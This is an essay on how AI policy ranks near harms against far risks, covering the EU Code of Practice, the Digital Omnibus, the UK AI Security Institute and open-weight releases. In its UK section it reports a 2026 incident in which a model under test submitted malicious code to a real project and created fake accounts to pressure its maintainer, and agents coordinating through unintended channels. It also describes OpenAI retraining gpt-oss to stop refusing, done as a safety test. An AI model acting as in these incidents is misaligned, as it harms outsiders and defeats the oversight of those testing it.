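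| Risk | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Concentration of power in AI companies | 55% |
| Disinformation and electoral targeting | 46% |
| Unfairness, bias and discrimination | 41% |
| Job losses and inequality | 32% |
| Erosion of citizens' knowledge and independent judgement | 32% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 23% |
| Safety and security of advanced AI | 23% |
| Opaque AI systems | 18% |

Discrimination got nine votes and advanced AI safety five, so replacing a few respondents could have reversed the order. Only two of the 22 came from industry. The wording also mattered, because a question about democratic societies encourages answers about elections and power, and biological weapons were not among the options. When Ojanen and colleagues asked about policy priorities instead, testing the safety of advanced models came second, behind transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. The experts,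 who answered two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, seem to have put present harms first without dismissing the others.

### How discrimination lost its place in the Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of large developers only in general terms, so the AI Office chose independent experts to chair the drafting of a more detailed Code of Practice. Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society commented. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

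| Version | Main list of risks | Discrimination and other fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Discrimination on the main list, large-scale privacy violations among possible additions |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A higher tier that included nuclear risks and loss of human oversight | Fundamental rights in a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration" |
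| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same four kinds of weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional, along with privacy, free expression and sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same as in the third draft | Developers must consider them when looking for further systemic risks, but judge for themselves which ones qualify |

Under the third draft, a developer had to define severity levels for each compulsory risk, including a level it would not accept. The drafters' note, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, confirms that these levels were mandatory only for the selected risks. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the developer had identified. A developer that left out discrimination would therefore not have had to define an unacceptable level of it, and no assessor would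 have had to point out the omission.

The main list also lost automated AI research, which could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. It kept cyber offence and manipulation, which already have victims, so the chairs did not simply rank far risks above near harms.

One of the chairs' reasons was that other laws, including the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems, were better suited to addressing the optional risks. The digital-rights group CDT, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), replied that those laws leave gaps. The high-risk rules apply to finished systems in certain uses, and many products built on a large model fall outside them. A chatbot that gives worse career advice to people who write in a minority dialect might not count as high-risk. The EU's law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from services with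 at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

CDT argued that even under the high-risk rules, the supplier of a hiring program has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information, and it usually cannot retrain the underlying model. CDT's argument somewhat overstates the difficulty, since the supplier can test several models and choose the least biased. But the supplier needs information to do so, and the draft required model developers to share little about their training data.

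The chairs also read the Act as covering only risks that arise from the special abilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination does not require an advanced model, since small hiring programs below California's threshold can also discriminate. CDT responded with research on dialect prejudice, in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern is general, some discrimination grows with capability and belongs on the list even under the chairs' reading. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act and Spain's representatives wrote to the Commission that the chairs' reading was wrong.

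A third reason was that the chairs wanted to make compliance as easy as possible, so they built on safety frameworks that many companies already used. 5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and others (2025) objected in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*, that all but one of the frameworks the chairs cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. If they were right, the Code adopted the companies' view of which dangers matter. The groups also feared that the chairs were under heavy pressure to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign.

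Several large developers had said they would not sign the second draft of the Code, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. Developers also disagreed about which risks the Code should list. Hugging Face's comment on the third draft, *EU AI Act*, argues that the compulsory risks would shut out smaller companies and researchers, and asks for a focus on "risks that present more immediate concerns". Most of the leading American developers signed the final Code, but Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

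### The Digital Omnibus postpones the high-risk rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start once technical standards and other compliance aids were ready, or by a final deadline if these were late. Parliament and the member states replaced this arrangement with fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin.

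| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, and marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
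| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up authorities, and keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

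The legislators also wrote that the amendments would not reduce the level of protection, which is hard to accept for the people affected during the delay. Suppose that a hiring program assesses 50,000 applicants a month and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of them because of bias, and that the high-risk duties would have halved this rate. The delay would then lead to 500 additional wrongful rejections a month, or 8,000 over 16 months. The legislators' explanation of the new dates includes no such estimate.

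The delay could exempt some products indefinitely, because the high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. A hiring program that first goes on sale in November 2027 can qualify for this exemption, whereas under the old date it would have had to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Developers of general-purpose models have no such open-ended exemption, since even models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

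But the Omnibus also added protection against near harms. It bans systems intended to create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the supplier has not taken reasonable precautions. This wording avoids the main objection to California's vetoed AB 1064, because a supplier that has taken reasonable precautions does not break the law just because a user gets around them.

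### Enforcement against the largest models

The Commission's new powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that would use these powers had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

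The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

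Several groups wanted the EU to go further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter calling for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The EU's rules for systemic risks were in force by late 2026, but it was too early to tell how much they lowered the risk.

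### Did Europe choose far risks over near harms?

The EU postponed some protections against present harms but gave the largest developers no postponement. Job applicants must wait until December 2027 for protections that were due in August 2026. These dates suggest that the EU put systemic risks first. But the disclosure rules went ahead, the EU added a ban on abusive image systems, and its official reasons for the delay do not include a wish to concentrate on catastrophes.

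Readiness largely explains why the EU postponed the high-risk rules but not the model rules. The model rules apply to a small number of companies under one central office, and the Code of Practice was finished a year before enforcement began. The high-risk rules apply to far more suppliers and users, and they need technical standards and working authorities in 27 countries. Readiness does not explain why the delay was so long. By mid-2026 several standards had been through public consultation and others were in the final stages of approval, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Under the Commission's plan, the rules could have started earlier if the standards were ready early. Fixed dates let companies plan with certainty, but applicants gain nothing if the standards arrive early.

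Industry pressure probably mattered too, though it cannot alone explain the difference. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies asked for a two-year pause of both the high-risk rules and the model rules. They got most of what they wanted on the high-risk rules but no delay to the model rules. Large model developers had already obtained a Code based on what many of them were doing anyway.

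Competitiveness fits the pattern better. The Omnibus reduces paperwork for smaller companies, and Ojanen and colleagues see the wider package as deregulation in response to geopolitical competition. High-risk duties burden many European manufacturers, banks and software firms, whereas most developers of the largest models are American or Chinese. A government that wanted to help its own companies would therefore postpone the high-risk rules first. Officials have not openly given this reason, so it remains an inference.

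The Code is better evidence of a deliberate ranking, because its chairs did put some dangers above others. But they assumed that the high-risk rules would deal with much of the discrimination they left out of the Code, and the EU postponed those rules a year after the final Code. General data-protection and equality laws still apply, but they do not require the supplier of a hiring program to test it for bias before selling it. The two decisions together created this gap, and there is no sign that anyone accepted it in exchange for reducing far risks.

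Some campaigners supported both aims. The Future Society and Pour Demain signed the 2025 letter that defended fundamental rights in the Code and were behind the 2026 letter that demanded full enforcement against the largest models. The two aims could still compete for staff. The Omnibus put the AI Office in charge of many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI inside very large platforms and search engines, so the Office's inspectors will have to divide their time between present harms and systemic risks. In the Delphi survey, 84 per cent of those who answered rated sufficient enforcement resources as important to keeping the rules effective. The Omnibus calls for adequate staff but does not set a number.

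## Which harms the UK's AI institute studies

Britain's AI institute has more freedom to choose its subjects than the EU's AI Office, but less power. It cannot fine a company or stop a release, so its main decision is what to study. The Conservative government that founded it in 2023 wanted it to test AI models for discrimination, dangerous knowledge and signs that they might escape control. In February 2025 a Labour minister took bias out of its remit.

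Critics were already warning before the institute opened that talk of human extinction would draw attention and public money away from people AI was already hurting. Britain is a useful test of that claim because its government funded research on far risks before other governments did.

### The Bletchley summit

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with the misuse of frontier models, unpredictable jumps in their abilities, and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought that existing international processes and national governments could deal with them better. That is a fair reason to narrow an international meeting, since a dangerous model released in one country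 can do damage in others, but it depends on those processes and governments actually dealing with the other harms.

Opponents doubted that. A few months earlier, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses, the editors of *Nature* had written that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, told Sunak in an open letter that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their examples included people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan.

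### The original remit

The institute grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its early tests were to cover four areas:

- abilities that help criminals and attackers, such as assistance with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons;
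- effects on society, including biased output, systemic discrimination, manipulation, and harm to privacy and mental health;
- how well a system's safeguards hold up against determined attackers;
- loss of control, including the ability to deceive operators or make copies of itself.

The institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a release. DSIT said the institute should do research that universities and companies could not or did not do, and noted that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

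Both considerations favour studying weapons over bias. An academic can ask a public chatbot to rate a thousand invented job applicants and publish the results, but cannot check its advice on nerve agents against classified research. The institute did have one advantage in studying bias, however, because some companies let it test models before release, when faults are easier to correct.

In a progress report from early 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield would lead its work on societal impacts. The institute had 23 technical researchers at the time and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

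### From "safety" to "security"

By early 2025, the international agenda was moving away from Bletchley's. France gave more attention to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest at the AI Action Summit, held in Paris that February. India focused its AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi a year later, on development and wider access to AI. Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration, which the British government said was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

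On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in it that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements could be true only if the institute had been doing little work on bias, despite its founding remit.

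Kyle (2025) gave fuller reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, that the public expected such a body to concentrate on serious risks, and that Britain could not benefit from AI's opportunities without reducing its dangers. Like the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice, he also argued that bias was being dealt with elsewhere. His examples were the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for projects that reduce discrimination, and DSIT's work on AI assurance (checking that a system is fit for use).

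When the government opened the competition in October 2023, it offered up to £400,000 in total. Five per cent of the institute's budget for 2025/26 would have been £3.3 million, about eight times as much. Britain's equality and data-protection regulators can also act against discrimination, so the state's effort went beyond the competition. But Kyle did not claim that anyone else would test the newest models for bias before their release.

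In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address the harms it had stopped focusing on. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory, warning that frontier models themselves have security weaknesses.

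In making the change, ministers kept the dangers they could describe as crime or security, whether near or far, and left out unfairness. Kyle created a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which already have victims. On far risks, he told Onwurah that the institute must consider dangers from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

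Diplomacy may also have played a part. At the Paris summit the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had criticised heavy regulation of AI and accused others of using it for censorship. Dropping "bias or freedom of speech" three days later removed two subjects likely to annoy the American government. Kyle did not give this as a reason, so it is an inference.

### Budget and research since the renaming

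In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published planned budgets that gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. DSIT described the £240 million for those four years as enough to maintain current operations, although inflation will reduce what it buys. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists the same sum as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, a share of 12 per cent. Much of the rest was for computing capacity and British AI companies, so both kinds of safety work competed for public money mainly with the promotion of AI.

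The institute (AISI) lists cyber misuse, safeguards, the autonomy of AI systems, alignment, and control (how to supervise systems that may be misaligned) among its research areas. It is also organising more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. Since the renaming, its staff have continued to study some social effects of AI, including political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

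Events in 2026 strengthened the case for the control work. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that in July an Anthropic model the institute was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Nobody was harmed, but research on a far risk had put an outsider at immediate risk. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and that established security measures and close monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this and the summer's other incidents. The institute halted the relevant tests and began tightening its security.

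In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million. Spread evenly over the four years of the earlier plan, that would raise its budget from £60 million to £90 million a year. The package also included £165 million to protect against biological threats and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

### The argument that extinction crowds out present harms

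*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers (Noema, July 2023), gives the fullest account of how this crowding out might work. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only some problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a frightening subject can draw everyone towards it. In their view, making extinction a global priority therefore takes attention and resources from documented harms such as surveillance, biased decisions and job losses.

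Their second point is that limits on releasing open models and training data make sense if the aim is to stop an AI system escaping human control, but could hinder transparency and action against monopolies. Researchers who must fill in questionnaires about extinction may spend less time checking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased.

Richards and colleagues write that prioritising the risk of extinction may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". They reason that a rogue AI would need things that do not exist yet, such as a fully automated economy or control over weapons of mass destruction. Each would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene, and work on today's problems would help with many of these. They do not want research on extinction to stop, and they accept that most of those raising the alarm are sincere.

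Resources are finite, but an hour that a legislator spends on deepfakes is also unavailable for loss of control. The asymmetry holds only if work on present harms also covers the far risk and people recognise each checkpoint in time, which brings back the evidence dilemma. The incidents of 2026 offer some support for both sides. Governments noticed them and responded, which fits the checkpoint argument. But in one case, according to Narayan, hundreds of agents had coordinated through unintended channels for several days, so a warning can come well after the behaviour starts.

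AlgorithmWatch, a German group that investigates automated decisions, put more of the blame on a way of reasoning. In its position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that work on accountability now and research on long-term safety could inform each other. They think this breaks down under the longtermist arithmetic that CEPS also attacked, in which a small chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future lives, outweighs any present harm. They make three criticisms of that reasoning:

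- It treats superintelligence as inevitable, although whether to build it is a political choice.
- It presents experts' guesses about unprecedented events as if they were measured frequencies.
- It looks neutral because everybody opposes extinction, yet it gives little weight to dignity and rights, which are hard to put into numbers.

They add that a focus on distant catastrophe suits AI companies, since preparing for one does not threaten their current business. They cite three signs of influence: $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety research, the British institute's alignment grants, and a fellowship that placed a policy adviser with an American senator who worked on AI legislation.

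The criticism of false precision is a good one, but it doesn't seem to explain the British decision. Neither DSIT's founding paper nor Kyle's letter multiplies probabilities by the number of people in future generations. Kyle wrote about security, crime and growth, and a minister with no interest in the far future could have signed the same letter. The spending figures show that safety research received money, but not that anyone would otherwise have spent it on research into discrimination. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar doubt about whether the fear of extinction caused the surge of interest and investment in AI. ChatGPT may have caused the surge, which may then have caused the fear.

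### What three survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of the claim, the effect on public concern. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

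Each participant saw five news headlines with opening paragraphs, all about either extinction, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in one newspaper's style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

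The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average ratings. The last column gives the p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The p-values are adjusted because the study tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
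| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
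| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes for present harms is negative, as would be expected if extinction headlines distracted people, and it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. In the first experiment, the headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. Participants in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

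The negative result deserves a little more caution than Hoes and Gilardi's title suggests. It came from the only experiment with British participants, and the experiment that failed to repeat it had only American ones. The first result may have been chance, but the American experiment cannot rule out a different reaction in Britain. Participants could also rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one vacant post has to choose between them. Reading five headlines is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage.

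### Searches, grants and policy in 2023

After extinction became a prominent subject in the spring of 2023, Google searches for well-known AI ethics researchers and organisations stayed level or rose. In one estimate, based on search data from January 2022 onwards, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Interest in copyright fell by 0.3, and most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate allows for general interest in AI but relies on the doubtful assumption that nothing else drove both kinds of search.

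Work on present harms also continued to receive funding. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants to groups doing this work, including the Algorithmic Justice League. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for it. But grants can take many months to arrange, so some of these decisions may predate the alarm about extinction.

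President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the largest models. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. At Bletchley, however, three of the four roundtables were about far risks. Overall, the evidence makes a sudden collapse of interest in present harms implausible. It doesn't rule out a smaller loss, because attention and funding might have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction.

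### How officials divide staff, money and legislative time

Neither the experiments nor the search and funding data show what happens inside a government. A minister may worry about bias as much as the public does and still assign the next 20 researchers to study biological weapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limit in Hoes and Gilardi's result, which is evidence against the claim that far risks distract individuals from near harms but doesn't show how institutions set agendas, fund research and use their experts.

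British research money went mainly to security, while legislative effort went more to present harms. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister pointed to a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and to an announced social media ban for under-16s. Britain had no comparable law on frontier models. Shortly before the speech, Narayan had said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, which a lawyer quoted by Breese called an overstatement. In the speech, he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

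If fear of extinction had been taking up Parliament's time, one would expect the opposite pattern. But the institute's published budget is a single line, so it does not show how many people worked on societal impacts before and after February 2025, or what they stopped doing. Even with that information, the cause would be uncertain, because the decision that excluded bias also added work on present crimes.

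In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British AI policy, beginning with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The report also notes that the institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to models before release. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Until ministers do so, the institute's choice of research subjects is the closest Britain has to an official ranking of AI's dangers.

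## Open weights: present uses and abuses against irreversible release

Some developers publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) so that anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own machines. Others keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through a website or a paid connection. Open weights give people cheap access to AI, but they give abusers a tool that nobody supervises. The far risk is that a developer publishes a model with a dangerous ability and then cannot take it back.

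A US government agency in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 each considered whether that risk justified holding models back. The agency recommended no restrictions for the time being, and OpenAI released its model after a short delay. Since then, Chinese companies have begun to publish models that are almost as good at hacking as models American companies had withheld.

### Uses and abuses today

People who run an open model themselves do not have to send their data to its developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. They can adapt the model to a narrow task, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it later. Open models are also cheap. Britain's AI Security Institute ran simulated cyberattacks with several models in 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At the developers' advertised prices, one long run cost about $85 with either of two Claude models,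 $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Researchers outside the large companies need weights for some of their work, such as studying what happens inside a model. Open weights may also make people less dependent on a few firms, though perhaps not by much. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, doubted in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that open weights would do much to reduce the biggest developers' dominance in the most advanced models, because training one still takes enormous computing power. It expected more competition among the products that companies build with open models.

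The best-documented present harm comes from image generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model whose training data included child sexual abuse material, can produce such material directly, and people have put modified versions into apps. With a few photographs of a real person, an abuser can adapt an open model to make realistic sexual images of that person. This used to take photo-editing skill and a lot of time. NTIA reported that the victims are disproportionately women and teenagers, and that the volume of images can overwhelm platforms' moderators and the police.

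A company that hosts an image generator can block requests for fake sexual images of real people, though not reliably. The fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. The open-weight model Stable Diffusion 1.5 has only 860 million parameters, so laws limited to the largest models do not cover it.

### What irreversibility changes

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or switch the model off. None of this works on a copy that someone else holds. A platform can delete the weights from its site, but people who have downloaded them can keep sharing them. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

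A made-up example shows how much this matters. A company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous ability that its testers missed. The ability would do $10 billion of damage if it stayed in circulation. Another month of testing would find it half the time, but the delay would cost users $20 million in lost benefits. If the company plans to publish the weights, the extra month prevents an average of

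0.5 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $50 million

of damage, which is more than the delay costs. If the company plans to host the model, and could withdraw it after 1 per cent of the damage, the same tests prevent only $500,000. They are no longer worth a month's delay.

Released weights cannot be recalled, which is a reason to test open models for longer than hosted ones. It justifies withholding a model permanently only if the tests reveal a danger, or if nobody can design tests good enough to trust. The argument also assumes that the release would give people a new ability. If they can already get it elsewhere, delaying the model prevents little or no damage.

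### NTIA's test of marginal risk

That condition was the basis of NTIA's report. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department for advice on open models, and NTIA received 332 public comments. It assessed only marginal risks, and it counted benefits in the same way. A risk had to pass three comparisons:

1. It must be greater with open weights than with a similar closed model.
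2. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small for the order's definition.
3. It must come from future open models over and above those already released. This condition matters mainly for policies that would restrict releases.

Suppose a planned open model could explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The risk would fail the first comparison if a hosted chatbot gave the same explanation to anyone who asked, and the second if a search engine could find it. If an older open model already explained it equally well, the risk would fail the third, because blocking the new model would achieve nothing. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

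NTIA judged that open image models had clearly increased the risk of sexual abuse images compared with both closed models and older technology. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and that someone with a design would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA thought future models might be different, especially if developers trained them on specialised data or made them much better at multi-step reasoning. It found the added risk of hacking unclear. It expected the main near-term effect to be more convincing phishing messages, and noted that defenders could use the same models to find weaknesses first.

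The strongest evidence of harm therefore concerned present abuse, but it did little to support the restrictions under discussion. The order's definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, while the image generators were far smaller and already on people's computers. A ban on publishing the next large language model would not have prevented the abuse NTIA had documented, and would have restricted the models for which NTIA had the least evidence of harm. NTIA never measured the two dangers on a common scale. Its summary lists as an open question how to weigh abuse images against the other risks and benefits.

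### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the models while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It thought restrictions would hinder safety research, might drive investment abroad, and would do little if other countries kept releasing weights. Some commenters also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects publishing weights. But promoting openness without monitoring would have left the government unable to see the risks develop.

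NTIA recommended monitoring, with restrictions as a later option. The government would choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and consider acting when a model crossed it. NTIA recognized that this might be too late, since the government could get proof of a dangerous ability only after someone had released a model that had it. It therefore proposed treating the best closed models as an early warning. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it.

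The Open Technology Institute, which favours open models, welcomed the report's broad approach in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024). But NTIA conceded that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The case for waiting depended on building that capacity in the time available. People targeted with fake images gained little, although NTIA suggested better moderation on the platforms that spread them.

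By 2026 governments were at least measuring how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and the lag was short. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released that June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI put the gap between leading open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Few legislatures could pass a restriction in that time, so this monitoring is useful only if the government has already decided what to do when a model crosses a threshold. In August 2026 it was still unclear what the US government would do about open models, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

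### OpenAI postpones gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to publish its first open language model since GPT-2. Fortune (2025) reported that, after the success of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness. DeepSeek's success also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to publish.

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice. Altman attributed the first delay, in June, to an unexpected research result, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*. In July, he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The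 Decoder (2025). OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

Developers had usually tested open models by checking how often they refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are weak evidence about the risks of a model that anyone can retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. OpenAI assumed a skilled group that could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on retraining it. It first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and left the model's other abilities intact. It then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared the results with other models.

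According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group considered two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, OpenAI's term for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this would mean giving novices real help in creating known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

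| Comparison | Result for gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Retrained, against OpenAI's closed o3, on OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest |
| Retrained, against o3, on tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio | About equal on average |
| Retrained, against DeepSeek's open R1 with web browsing, on SecureBio's tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Retrained, against human experts, at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse |
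| Retrained, against o3, on hacking tests | Worse overall |
| As released, without browsing, against other open models in biology | Another open model scored at or near its level on most tests |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the advisory group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was too. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but thought it would not advance the frontier much. They had not retrained the competing open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

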